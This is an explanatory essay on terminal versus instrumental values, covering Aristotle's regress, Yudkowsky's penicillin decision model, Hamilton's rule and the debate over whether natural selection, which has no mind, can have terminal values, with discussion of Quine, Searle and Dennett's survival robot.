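# Terminal and instrumental values: can a value be terminal without a mind that holds it?

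## What terminal and instrumental values are

A terminal value is something valued for its own sake, not for what it leads to. Philosophers also call it a final or ultimate end. An instrumental value is something valued only because it is expected to lead to something else that is valued. Money is the usual example of an instrumental value, and happiness of a terminal one. The distinction was made for people, who want things and can often say why. Natural selection is a harder case. It favours genes that spread, but it is unclear whether something without a mind can pursue anything for its own sake.

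The dispute in this form comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Uncategories and empty categories*, the user PhilGoetz argued that the terminal values behind human behaviour concern the frequencies of genes, and that whatever people consciously care about is therefore instrumental. One commenter defended him, arguing that genetic fitness fits the definition of a terminal value. Another replied that evolution has no mind and so has no terminal values. Both sides relied on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values, which is much older than the forum. The exchange was under way by 16 February 2015, when one reply linked to an older LessWrong post, *Human errors, human values*.

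### Aristotle's regress

People usually want one thing for the sake of another, and want that in turn for the sake of something else. In Aristotle's example, a craftsman makes bridles for riding, and cavalrymen ride to win battles.

In the second chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that such chains must stop. Suppose we choose everything for the sake of something else. Then the point of the bridle is riding, the point of riding is victory, the point of victory is some further thing, and so on without limit, and nothing in the chain has a point of its own. Desire would then be "empty and vain", in the translation that Hardie (1965) quotes in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*. Since our desires are not empty, there must be something we want for itself.

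Aristotle also concludes that this final end is the chief good, and Hardie takes him to hold that every man has, or should have, a single end at which he aims. The regress argument shows only that each chain stops somewhere, and one could stop at friendship and another at knowledge. It also does not account for the possibility of a circle, in which a person wants health for the sake of work and work for the sake of health.

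The limit that matters for natural selection is that the argument starts from desire. It shows that a creature that wants anything as a means must want something as an end, but it doesn't settle whether a process that wants nothing also has ends.

### A decision system with numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence who founded LessWrong, draws the distinction more exactly in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He points out that in ordinary English a man can say that he wants his sister to live and that he wants to give her penicillin, using the same verb for two kinds of wanting. He therefore describes a very simple decision system in which the two cannot be confused.

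The system has four parts. The first is a list of actions, here giving the sister penicillin or not giving it. The second is a list of outcomes, here that she lives or that she dies. The third is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The fourth is a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action. Her probability of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it.

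To compare the actions, the system computes the expected utility of each one. It multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

Expected utility of penicillin = (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9

Expected utility of no penicillin = (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3

It then picks the action with the higher figure, which is penicillin.

The utility function has entries for the sister living and for her dying, but none for penicillin. The drug's whole advantage, 0.9 against 0.3, comes from the probabilities, which represent what the system believes about the drug's effects. Terminal values are part of the utility function, while instrumental values are part of the system's beliefs about what leads to what.

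As Yudkowsky notes, the bare system strictly has no instrumental values, because in it actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values return once we add intermediate steps. If some state B tends to produce C however B comes about, a planner who wants C can save effort by first looking for a way to B. B then has instrumental value, but only as a shortcut in the calculation. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wants to get into the car, but would not get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. Getting in that way would not lead to driving anywhere, so the planner drops the shortcut and considers the outcomes directly.

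The system also helps answer an old argument that people care only about their own states of mind. On that view, a mother who helps her son wants the happiness of believing that he is well. Yudkowsky replies that she has to imagine a future to evaluate it, but the future she imagines is one where her son is alive, and she acts to bring that about. If her utility function scored only her own beliefs, she would be indifferent between a living son and a convincing illusion of one. So a value can be about something outside every mind and may still need a mind to hold it. The question about natural selection is whether it does need one.

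### Changing the belief

If instrumental values depend on beliefs about consequences, they should change when those beliefs change, while terminal values should stay the same. The table below tests this. It keeps the utility at 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, so the expected utility of each action equals her chance of living. The first row uses Yudkowsky's numbers, and the other two change only the belief about the drug.

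| What the system believes about penicillin | Expected utility with it | Expected utility without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cures her | 0.9 | 0.3 | Give it |
| It has no effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | No preference |
| It harms her | 0.1 | 0.3 | Withhold it |

The wish to give penicillin disappears in the second row and reverses in the third. The preference for a living sister stays the same in all three rows and explains each choice.

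Yudkowsky himself raises a difficulty. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would not give her the penicillin. The value of her survival then looks conditional on its consequences too, as if it had been instrumental all along, and that seems wrong.

We can resolve this by scoring the two things separately. Suppose her survival counts for 1 and the loss of the Earth for minus 1,000 (the figures are only for illustration). Saving her and losing the Earth totals minus 999, while letting her die and keeping the Earth totals 0, so he lets her die. He cares more about the Earth, but he still values her survival, which counts for 1 in the first total. If the Earth were lost in either case, he would prefer that she lived, because minus 999 is higher than minus 1,000.

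We can test whether an agent values X terminally by changing what it believes X will lead to, while holding equal everything else it cares about, and seeing whether it still prefers X to the absence of X. If the preference disappears, X was only instrumental. If it stays just as strong, X was only terminal. If it weakens but remains, X was both, as eating is for most people, who enjoy a meal and also expect it to keep them alive.

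The test is hard to run on real people. Suppose a campaigner wants to ban guns because she thinks a ban would reduce crime. If she came to believe that it would increase crime, she might well change sides. Reducing crime is itself a means to longer and happier lives. Her opponent may share her aim of reducing crime and dispute only whether a ban would achieve it, or he may also value freedom, either for itself or for what it brings. Yudkowsky doubts that people store the history of how their values came to depend on one another, and he thinks the human brain barely distinguishes the two kinds of value, so a means pursued for long enough can feel exactly like an end. An honest answer to a hypothetical question is therefore evidence about a person's terminal values, but it can mislead.

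### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection happens wherever organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose that in a population that reproduces by copying, one organism in a hundred carries a variant that gives its bearers 10 per cent more offspring per generation. The odds that an organism carries the variant start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by 1.1 each generation. About half the population carries it after 48 generations, and about 99 in a hundred do after 96. When biologists say that selection "favours" the variant, they need only mean that it spreads in this way.

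This report calls reproductive success the criterion of selection, meaning the measure by which a process keeps some variants and drops others. The term leaves open whether the process values what it selects for. Likewise, an "optimiser" is any process, with or without a mind, that reliably pushes the world towards states that score higher on some measure.

Counting only an organism's own offspring is incomplete, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. A gene that leads its bearer to help a sister can spread through the sister's children, even if the bearer has fewer children as a result. Biologists therefore use inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives, weighted by how closely they are related.

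In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such help pays. A gene for helping spreads if

r × B > C

where r is the relatedness of the two animals, B is the number of extra offspring that the recipient gains, and C is the number that the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2. If the help costs one offspring and gives a sibling three more, then 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, and the gene spreads.

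We can see why by counting copies of the gene. A parent with one copy of a rare gene passes it to each child with probability 1/2, so if the helper has one fewer child, half a copy is lost on average. The sibling carries the gene with probability 1/2 and, if so, passes it to each of three extra children with probability 1/2. This adds three quarters of a copy on average, which is more than the half copy lost. With two extra children, the gain and loss would be equal.

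In the LessWrong thread, a commenter applied the same reasoning to vows of celibacy and thought that someone who would have had two children must enable a sibling to have four extra. By Hamilton's rule, 1/2 × 4 = 2, which only equals the two children given up, so the gene would gain only if the sibling had a fifth extra child. Another commenter thought this kind of help was far more plausible in ants. Ant sisters with the same father have a relatedness of 3/4, so giving up one offspring to help a sister benefits the gene if she has more than one and a third extra offspring as a result.

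These sums don't include what the ant or the celibate wants. A gene for helping may work through a fixed response to a smell or, in humans, through love for the people one grew up with. Someone can help her brother out of love without ever having heard of relatedness.

### What a value does and where it came from

The loving sister raises two questions, often treated as one in the LessWrong dispute. The first, about role, is whether she wants her brother's welfare for itself or as a means to something further. The second, about origin, is what made her into someone who wants it. The change-of-belief test answers the first. Suppose she learns that her brother cannot have children, so helping him will not spread any genes. If she goes on caring about him as before, she was never choosing his welfare as a means to fitness. Hamilton's rule can still explain why she came to care about him.

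A commenter in the thread applied much the same test to their own values. The commenter wanted grandchildren, believing they would bring happiness, and said that this wish might change if the grandchildren seemed likely to be unhappy, but the wish for happiness would not. Happiness was therefore the end and grandchildren the means, the reverse of what one would expect if reproduction were the goal. An opponent answered that the reason for all such values, "if traced back far enough, lies in genetic fitness". The commenter replied that what caused the values made no difference to what they were.

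Someone else then parodied the appeal to origins by saying that the reasons, traced back far enough, lie in atoms. The reply was that selection pushes the evolution of a species or its values in a particular direction, while atoms do not. That is a fair reason to stop the history at selection rather than physics. But it is still a point about history, and it doesn't change the role the commenter gave the grandchildren.

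People who use contraception still want sex even when they know it won't produce a child. According to *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. An agent that cared only about its fitness would still eat, because it would expect starvation to reduce it. Yudkowsky uses this case against the idea that such an agent would starve unless its designer gave it a separate terminal value for food. If the agent became convinced that a meal would reduce the spread of its genes, it would stop eating, whereas most people told the same thing would finish the meal.

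According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Terminal Value*, values such as survival, friendship and curiosity were instrumental to genetic fitness in the environment where humans evolved, and have since become terminal values for humans. The entry likewise does not count the purpose a machine's makers built it for as one of the machine's own terminal values.

One of the entry's examples doesn't fit that distinction well. The entry describes a simple chess program that tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead, and calls this an instrumental value that serves an implicit terminal value of winning. The programmer certainly wrote the rule to help the program win. But if the program contains only the rule about pieces, it has no belief that pieces lead to victory, so there is no such belief to change. It will keep collecting pieces even in positions where doing so loses the game.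 Judged by its role in the program, piece value is therefore a terminal value.

*Human errors, human values* uses two cases to argue that learning what a desire evolved for does not oblige a person to treat it as a means to that end. People want to punish criminals even where a painless and cheaper way to prevent crime exists. Most readers of an earlier post on punishment had called this an error, because the desire probably evolved to reduce crime and reasoning can now do that better. But the desire for sex evolved to produce children, and there are more efficient ways to produce children than looking for partners in bars for ten years. By the same reasoning, the desire for sex would be an error to erase. Few people would accept that, and anyone who rejects it needs a reason other than evolutionary origin to condemn the desire to punish.

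Natural selection is harder to examine because it has no beliefs about consequences that we could change. The nearest substitute is to change the consequences themselves. Several kinds of fish whose ancestors settled in dark caves lost their working eyes where sight no longer helped them reproduce, much as the wish for penicillin disappears when the drug no longer helps the sister. Reproductive success remained the criterion of selection throughout. Someone who thinks selection has a terminal value can point to this parallel. A critic can answer that the sister's case involved a person whose preference stayed the same, while the cave involved only a regularity in which fish left descendants.

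## The view that only minds have terminal values

A critic who says that the cave contained only a regularity needs to explain why a regularity is not enough. One commenter in the LessWrong thread tried to. An opponent had said that a terminal value is one that exists for its own sake, and that inclusive genetic fitness qualifies because natural selection slowly replaces things of lower fitness with things of higher fitness. The commenter replied that "sakes" are mental concepts and that there are none outside minds. Set out in steps, the argument is:

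1. A terminal value exists for its own sake.
2. Sakes are mental concepts, and nothing outside a mind contains any.
3. Evolution has no mind.
4. So fitness is not a terminal value of evolution.

The commenter agreed that evolution selects for fitness, but held that a selection criterion is different from a terminal value. On this view, which we can call the mind-only view, only something with a mind can have a terminal value.

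The argument has a small gap. A biologist might come to care about the spread of genes for its own sake, and fitness would then be the biologist's terminal value. To reach a conclusion about evolution, we have to add that whatever has a terminal value must hold it in its own mind. Few people would dispute that, since one person's wish for a garden does not give the neighbours the same wish.

The view doesn't conflict with the biology. Hamilton's rule still predicts which genes for helping will spread. But the view does undermine PhilGoetz's argument that human values are instrumental because they serve the terminal values of genes. If only minds have terminal values, genes and selection have none for human values to serve.

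One of PhilGoetz's premises can also support the mind-only view. *Uncategories and empty categories* relies partly on the fact that people did not know about allele frequencies (how common each variant of a gene is) until recently. On the mind-only view, this fact shows that allele frequencies were never anyone's terminal value, because nobody had them in mind. An early reply to the post argued similarly that the brain cannot observe reproductive success directly, so it must work with substitutes that went along with it in the past, and those substitutes would then be the human terminal values.

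PhilGoetz answered that genetic values are terminal because they serve no other values and so do not change, while human preferences shift with the environment. But a change in a preference does not by itself show that the preference was instrumental. Someone who loses all interest in music after a stroke may have loved it for itself until then. Under the change-of-belief test, a change is evidence that a preference was instrumental only when it comes from a new belief about consequences.

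### Not caring where a value came from

The same commenter also suggested recognising a terminal value by whether its holder has stopped caring how it arose and cares only about fulfilling it.

The commenter's example was love. Suppose an engaged man stays faithful even though other partners might give him more or healthier children. He then learns that his attachment depends on hormones, and that the capacity for it spread because couples who stayed together raised more surviving children. His love passes the test because he finds this interesting but loves his fiancée exactly as before.

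Suppose a woman who has wanted to be a surgeon since childhood realises at thirty that the wish began as an attempt to please her father, and she loses interest in surgery. Her ambition fails the test for a terminal value, but two different histories fit the facts. She may have wanted her father's approval all along, with surgery only as a means to it. Or she may have come to want surgery for itself, in which case the ambition was terminal until the discovery embarrassed her so much that she stopped wanting it. Her reaction shows whether she still endorses the ambition now that she knows its history, but not whether it was terminal before.

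The test can also mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one. A man who takes an umbrella to work every day may not care how he picked up the habit, but he would leave the umbrella at home if it stopped keeping him dry.

The test is better read as a check on whether new information about how something works would change the preference for it, which makes it a version of the change-of-belief test. The commenter also wrote about not caring how love is *implemented*, and about details at a lower level of reality that we can throw out without changing our judgement of the thing. Someone in love does not much mind which chemicals are involved, whereas someone who wants banknotes cares a good deal about how they work, because notes that shops refuse are no use.

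PhilGoetz objected that prejudices and errors of reasoning would pass the test as easily as love. This objection is serious if the test is meant to decide which human values deserve keeping, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of which values are terminal, since people can want bad things for their own sake.

The test does not help decide whether natural selection has terminal values. Selection does not care how reproductive success became its criterion, but, like a river, it does not care about anything. Something can pass only if it cares about fulfilling the value, so the test assumes that the holder has a mind. It therefore cannot be evidence that every terminal value needs a mind.

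### Are there any sakes?

The second step of the argument treats sakes as things that only minds contain. But philosophers have for decades used "sake" as a standard example of a noun that names nothing.

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, decides which things to accept as existing by looking at what we need to generalise about when we state our theories carefully. We need to say that there is a dog or a number with a certain property, but we never need to say this of sakes. The word "sake" appears only in "for the sake of" and its variants, so Quine proposes to treat the whole phrase as a simple preposition, without analysing its parts. "She did it for Mary's sake" is then about the woman, what she did and Mary, and does not refer to a sake.

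He treats units of measurement in much the same way. We can take "length in miles" as a relation between a place and a number, which holds between Manhattan and the number 11. We then avoid the puzzle that arises if miles are things, which is whether they are all alike and, if they are, how there can be two hundred of them between Boston and New York.

Daniel Dennett, who studied under Quine, took the same line in his first book, *Content and Consciousness*. In passages quoted in *Sakes Exist* (Haze 2025), he holds that "for my sake" functions as a single word, which we write with spaces only for reasons of etymology and taste. He imagines a conversation about how old Smith's sake is and whether it can receive benefits after Smith dies, and he dismisses the exchange as nonsense. Gilbert Ryle, who supervised Dennett at Oxford, had a related complaint about the mind. According to the London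 Review of Books' *I've Been Thinking*, we can do things for another person's sake without locating any sakes, and the question of where the mind fits into the material world rests on a similar mistake about language.

If Quine and Dennett are right, there are no sakes in minds either. A mother can act for her son's sake without having a sake in her head. The argument as worded would then show that she has no terminal values, for the same reason that evolution has none. That conclusion would agree with PhilGoetz's post, which counts human terminal values among its "empty categories", meaning categories that nothing could belong to, but it would contradict the commenter, who was defending human terminal values.

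The concept of a volcano exists only in minds, but volcanoes erupt whether or not anyone is thinking about them. So if the commenter replied that the *concept* of a sake exists only in minds, that would not show that sakes themselves do.

Haze argues against Quine and Dennett that sakes exist. Quine's argument shows at most that we can get by without mentioning them, and plenty of things exist that nobody needs to mention. Questions about sakes aren't nonsense either, since we can make a reasonable attempt to answer them. For example, the philosopher Simon Evnine suggested that two sakes are the same when they belong to the same person. Haze extends this from persons to things in general, because we also do things for a cat's sake, or for the sake of having a good time.

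The argument still fails, because a good time has a sake, on Haze's account, but no mind. Haze also holds that what exists does not generally depend on what we think. So if sakes exist in this sense, we have no reason to suppose they are mental.

Dennett later became more willing to count everyday things as real. In *Kinds of Things*, Dennett (2011) complained that philosophers' lists of what exists had been too "reductive and minimalist", and pointed to the great variety of things in what Wilfrid Sellars called the manifest image, the world as it appears to us in ordinary life. Tallis, in *Naming Airy Nothings*, discusses a 2012 essay by Dennett called "Sakes and Dints", whose examples include haircuts and smithereens. The LessWrong commenter made a similar point about chairs, which are real although they are not among the basic objects of physics. Sakes might be real in the same relaxed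 sense, but they would still be no more mental than haircuts.

The phrase "for its own sake" suggests where the argument went wrong. When a woman wants to hear music for its own sake, the sake, if there is one, is the music's. Her mind is relevant because she *wants* to hear it. So the mind-only view should rest on what wanting involves rather than on sakes.

### Wanting as ranking outcomes

Haze mentions that people could sometimes say "I did it with him in mind" instead of "I did it for his sake". That is close to what the commenter needed. Having someone in mind means having some inner state that stands for him, and an inner state can also stand for an event that has not happened and may never happen. This is what philosophers mean when they say that a mind represents something. The repaired argument uses representation in place of sakes:

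1. To want something for its own sake is to rank represented outcomes that include it above those that lack it, and not because of anything further it leads to.
2. Natural selection represents no outcomes. It acts only on results that have already happened.
3. So natural selection wants nothing for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's decision system satisfies the first premise. It scores the sister's survival and her death before either has happened. At most one of these outcomes will happen, but both affect the choice. The process by which a gene spreads, in contrast, never compares a future in which the gene is common with one in which it is rare.

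We can see the difference when a harmful step comes before a beneficial one. Suppose a mutation reduces its bearers' offspring by 5 per cent on its own but increases them by 20 per cent when combined with a second mutation. A breeder who knew this would protect the animals with the first mutation and wait for the second. Selection acts against those animals from the start. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers is multiplied by 0.95 in every generation, so it falls by about 40 per cent in ten. The second mutation may turn up by luck before the first is gone, but its future benefit does nothing to keep the first in the population.

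This example shows that selection has no foresight, but not that it has no terminal values. A creature needs foresight to pursue means, but a newborn baby may want warmth for its own sake and have no idea how to get it. The argument therefore depends on representation rather than planning. Its defender has to say that something in the baby represents being warm, however crudely, and that nothing in natural selection represents anything.

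The repair also changes what counts as a mind. Nothing in the description of Yudkowsky's system suggests that it feels anything, but it ranks the outcomes it represents, so under the repaired argument it has a terminal value. So does the chess program that counts its pieces. Anyone who thinks that only conscious beings can want things needs a stricter first premise and a separate defence of it.

Someone who thinks that feedback is enough for a terminal value will object that even the weaker form of that premise excludes selection by definition. The mind-only view needs an independent reason to think that goals require representation.

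### Woodfield on goals and Searle on functions

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield gave such a reason in his 1976 book *Teleology*. He held that our basic concept of a goal is of something a creature desires. A cat that creeps through the grass to catch a bird wants the bird and believes creeping is a way to get it. To have the goal, the cat must have an inner state *about* catching the bird.

A case Israel Scheffler described in 1959 shows why the inner state matters. A cat crouches outside a mousehole, waiting for a mouse, but the hole is empty. We cannot explain its goal as a relation between the cat and the mouse it will catch, because there is no such mouse. Nor can we define the goal as the result its behaviour produces, because the cat might wait all afternoon and catch nothing. If the cat represents a mouse, the difficulty goes away, since a representation can exist without the thing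 it stands for.

Selection has nothing like the waiting cat. As a species dwindles towards extinction, individual animals go on looking for food and mates, and many of them may represent what they are looking for. But selection consists only of births and deaths, and although deaths now outnumber births, nothing in the process is still directed at the survival of the species or the spread of any gene.

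A critic could explain the cat's crouching without representation, as theories of biological function do, by saying that cats crouch at holes because crouching caught mice for their ancestors. This explains what the behaviour is for, but a defender of the mind-only view can answer that the cat's own goal is a separate matter. Woodfield's account is also less strict than the name "mind-only" suggests, because he allowed a broader sense of "goal" in which the inner state need only be analogous to a desire. The cat clearly meets this broader standard and natural selection still does not, but whether simple organisms and machines meet it is very much open to argument.

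John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) supports the view by explaining why nature looks so full of purposes if it has none. It is a fact that the heart pumps blood. But when we call pumping blood the heart's *function*, Searle argues, we add a value of our own, because we already take survival to be good. He imagines people whose highest value was to glorify God by making thumping noises. The physical facts about hearts would be the same, but for these people the heart's function would be to thump, and a louder heart would be a better one.

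The heart beats to move the blood, and moving the blood keeps the animal alive. Aristotle described chains of purposes like this one. On Searle's account, the chain stops at the animal's survival because our own concern stops there, and someone who calls fitness the goal of evolution reads a value into the process in much the same way. Fitness could still be a terminal value for an observer who cared about it for its own sake, but the value would belong to the observer and not to evolution.

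The obvious objection is that biologists discover functions. In the seventeenth century William Harvey discovered that the heart circulates the blood, and not by deciding what to value. Searle answers that once we have a framework of values, we can make discoveries within it. Given that we care about survival, it is a matter of fact which organs contribute to it and how.

That answer covers Harvey, but it is less convincing about the framework itself. Biologists say that the function of a parasite's hooks is to help it hold on to its host's gut, and they can say this without wishing the parasite well. Searle can reply that they are adopting the parasite's survival as a standard when they describe the hooks. But then nobody has to value that standard, which weakens the link between functions and terminal values. Searle's account shows how observers could be the source of nature's apparent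 purposes, but it does not rule out another source. Woodfield's argument supports the mind-only view more directly.

### Can evolution learn?

All of this assumes that natural selection is mindless. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry give some reason to reconsider that assumption in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). They argue that evolution can learn, and that this is more than a loose comparison, because some evolutionary processes follow the same principles as the learning systems that computer scientists study.

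Their main example is how genes regulate one another as an organism develops. Suppose the environment changes from time to time but always favours either long legs with a long neck or short legs with a short neck. At first, separate mutations affect the legs and the neck, and most changes produce a mismatched animal. Then a mutation makes neck growth follow leg growth. The offspring of animals with this mutation vary in the combinations that work, so the mutation spreads. From then on, a single mutation can lengthen both the legs and the neck.

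The lineage now carries information about its past, namely that long legs and long necks go together. If the environment later favours animals taller than any before, mutations will tend to produce tall animals with matching proportions. Watson and Szathmáry compare this with the way a learning system does well on new examples. The system does well because a pattern it learned from past examples happens to continue, not because it has any knowledge of the future.

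In 2017 Kostas Kouvaris, Watson and colleagues extended the comparison in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*. In their simulations, conditions such as noise and a penalty for each connection, which stop a learning system from fitting its past examples too closely, also helped evolved patterns of development produce useful new forms.

This work qualifies the second premise of the repaired argument. Selection still acts only on results that have happened, but those results can shape which variations appear next. In the case of the two mutations, a lineage with the right developmental link might make both changes in one step and skip the harmful stage, which could easily be mistaken for foresight. Some philosophers may also say that the link between legs and neck *represents* the fact that the two go together, and this view should not be confidently dismissed.

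Even so, what evolution learns looks much more like a belief than a desire. There is an exact parallel between selection and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and Dániel Czégel, Szathmáry and colleagues explored it in *Bayes and Darwin* in 2022. In each generation:

new frequency = old frequency × fitness ÷ average fitness

Bayes' rule has the same form:

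new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

Here the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In the earlier example, 1 organism in 100 carries a variant that gives its bearers 10 per cent more offspring. Average fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so the variant's new frequency is 0.011 ÷ 1.001, or about 0.01099. A hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 100 also rises to about 0.01099 after evidence that is 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

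In this parallel, the frequencies of the variants correspond to degrees of belief, and fitness corresponds to the strength of the evidence. Nothing corresponds to a utility function, the part of Yudkowsky's decision system that contains its terminal values.

A defender of evolutionary goals could instead compare fitness to a reward that the lineage learns to obtain more of. That gives the process a measure of success. But a reward can strengthen whatever behaviour came before it without the learner representing the reward or preferring it to anything. The comparison describes how the lineage changes, and the dispute is about whether that is enough for a terminal value.

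Later work has also made learning seem a weaker sign of a mind. In *Toward a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2022), Vitaly Vanchurin, Eugene Koonin and colleagues modelled evolution, including the origin of life, with the mathematics of neural networks. Christopher Buckley, Watson and colleagues went further in *Natural Induction* (2024). They modelled networks of springs that give way slightly under strain, and disturbed them occasionally. Over many disturbances the springs adjusted, and the networks settled more and more often into arrangements of unusually low energy. Such a network stores a trace of its past states and generalises from them, without natural selection. If this counts as learning, a network of springs can learn, though few people would say that the springs want to be at rest.

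## The view that a process's terminal value is whatever it optimises

PhilGoetz's account of terminal values does not mention wanting, so the fact that the springs want nothing is no objection to it. In a comment under *Uncategories and empty categories*, he wrote that a system's terminal values are whatever the system optimises, and that this depends on "what provides feedback and error-correction". We can call this the feedback view. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, so its feedback keeps the room near 20 degrees. On the feedback view, a room at 20 degrees is the thermostat's terminal value, although the thermostat has no wishes.

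PhilGoetz thought the feedback for humans comes from reproduction. He concluded that humans optimise reproductive success, and that love, happiness and everything else they care about is instrumental.

### From genes to human values

His original post reaches this conclusion in four steps:

1. Humans are the means by which genes reproduce themselves.
2. Human behaviour implements a utility function whose terminal values all concern the frequencies of alleles (variants of a gene).
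3. Until recently, nobody knew about allele frequencies.
4. So nothing that people think they value is a terminal value.

The conclusion follows if we accept the claim about the utility function. A child's happiness is not an allele frequency, since a parent who adopts can have a happy child without spreading their own alleles. Someone might object that people valued allele frequencies under another name, as they wanted water before anyone knew it was H2O, but that comparison works only if the two things are identical, as water and H2O are.

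The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. Human bodies may exist because they were good at copying genes, but it doesn't follow that human behaviour ranks outcomes by allele frequency. One commenter argued that a process that maximises fitness produced the workings of the brain, but the brain itself need not maximise fitness. If every brain did, selection would have nothing left to eliminate. PhilGoetz answered that he was using "maximise" loosely, meaning that humans increase fitness as any search method improves a complicated function, slowly, unreliably and sometimes in the wrong direction. He added that in some cases today they no longer increase it.

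He also compared the brain to a computer that controls a robot arm. The computer only calculates numbers, which the motors turn into movement. He argued that the brain can likewise increase fitness without representing it. The comparison does show that a program can have effects that don't appear in its code. But an engineer or a sensor corrects the numbers if the arm keeps missing its target, whereas nothing corrects someone's desires if they stop increasing that person's fitness. Selection only affects how many people in later generations have similar desires.

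PhilGoetz concluded from the same argument that if people's terminal values are about the frequencies of gene variants, different people's values conflict and nobody can combine them into one consistent set. The frequencies of a gene's variants add up to 100 per cent, so if one variant rises from 30 to 31 per cent, the others must fall by one percentage point in total. A commenter suggested taking the present gene pool as given and defining human values to suit it. That would give a fixed standard, but selection does not favour today's frequencies over any others.

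One of his own examples counts against his account. He claimed that, according to current theories of behaviour, evolution programmed parents to want their children not to be gay. Parents who accept a gay son, he wrote, "have overwritten their terminal genetic values with instrumental human values". This could not happen in Yudkowsky's decision system, where penicillin is worth giving only because it helps the sister to live, so the wish to give it can never outweigh the wish for her to live. If the parents' concern for their son's happiness can override a genetic value, it cannot matter to them only because of that value, and it looks much more like a terminal value of their own.

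### Two criteria that can disagree

PhilGoetz called genetic values terminal because they serve no further values and therefore do not change, and because reproduction provides the feedback. These two reasons can lead to different conclusions about whether a value is terminal.

The thermostat's owner chose 20 degrees in order to be comfortable. The feedback maintains that setting, so the setting is terminal on the feedback view, even though it serves the owner's comfort. Conversely, an old woman may want her family's letters to stay together after her death, and want this for no further reason, though she will never get feedback on whether it happened. PhilGoetz could say that earlier feedback shaped the brain that formed the wish. That would explain how she came to have the wish, but not what further purpose it serves, if any.

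The point about change is also less clear than it seems. The variants that selection favours do change. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, selection favoured dark peppered moths, and when the air became cleaner it favoured pale ones again. Throughout, it favoured whichever moths reproduced more. But we can describe human preferences just as generally. A girl who loves sweets and hates olives may grow into a woman with the opposite tastes, though she has wanted food that tastes good all along.

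### Dennett's survival robot

The idea that human goals come from genes had a philosophical version before LessWrong existed. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs protection and energy for more than four hundred years. A fixed building might end up in the way of a new road, so the traveller puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger.

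While the traveller sleeps, the robot must find energy, recognise threats and make plans on its own. It must also compete or form alliances with other robots carrying sleepers. It will develop goals that nobody gave it directly, some of which may take a century to achieve. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

Dennett was arguing against philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Searle, who thought that a machine's states have meaning only because people give it to them. On their view, the robot does not really have goals, and we speak as if it did only because it serves the sleeper's. Dennett replied that humans are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's goals derive from the sleeper's, then ours derive from our genes. If our goals are real even so, the fact that the robot's goals are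 derived does not show that they are unreal.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he was dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed the suggestion as too radical, because the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But philosophers could accept that natural selection shaped human bodies and still doubt that this settles whose goals people have.

Unlike genes, the sleeper wants to survive and can foresee some of the dangers. Dennett himself says that genes "could not be more stupid". He treats natural selection as the designer instead, and holds that it responds to reasons without representing them. So he accepts the premise that selection represents nothing, but denies that goals must begin with something that represents them.

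This supports PhilGoetz less than it may appear to, because a goal can be derived without being instrumental. Suppose another robot persuades the survival robot to spend a century building a cathedral. Then the capsule fails and the sleeper dies. If the robot learns of this and carries on building as before, it was not building for the sleeper's benefit, even though it exists only because the sleeper wanted protection. Dennett thinks people can likewise learn to ignore the preservation of their genes and decide for themselves what the highest good is.

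### Why not entropy?

One commenter thought that PhilGoetz relied on a hidden definition of a terminal value as the goal of the "least-caused" optimisation process. If we trace human desires back to evolution, the commenter argued, we have no reason to stop there. Evolution is a physical process, so it obeys the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system (roughly, how far its energy has spread out) does not fall. The hidden definition would therefore make more entropy the terminal value of people, ants and evolution itself.

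Part of PhilGoetz's reply was that humans reduce entropy locally, so it would be strange to say that they maximise it. But a fridge also reduces entropy locally while raising the total. If it removes 100 joules of heat from food at 275 kelvin (about 2 °C), the food's entropy falls by 100 ÷ 275, or about 0.36 joules per kelvin. If it uses 30 joules of electricity to do this, it releases 130 joules into a kitchen at 295 kelvin, and the kitchen's entropy rises by 130 ÷ 295, or about 0.44 joules per kelvin. Living bodies likewise stay ordered by giving off heat and waste, so local reductions do not answer the objection.

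His other reply, that the feedback to the human system occurs at reproduction, works. Suppose two variants of an animal leave the same number of offspring, but one burns more food and gives off more heat. It produces more entropy, but selection doesn't favour it. If the thriftier variant uses the food it saves to raise one more offspring, selection favours the thrifty animals, although each of them produces less entropy than its rival. Entropy affects which variants spread only when it affects reproduction. Feedback also has no errors to correct in the case of entropy, since no animal ever breaks the second law.

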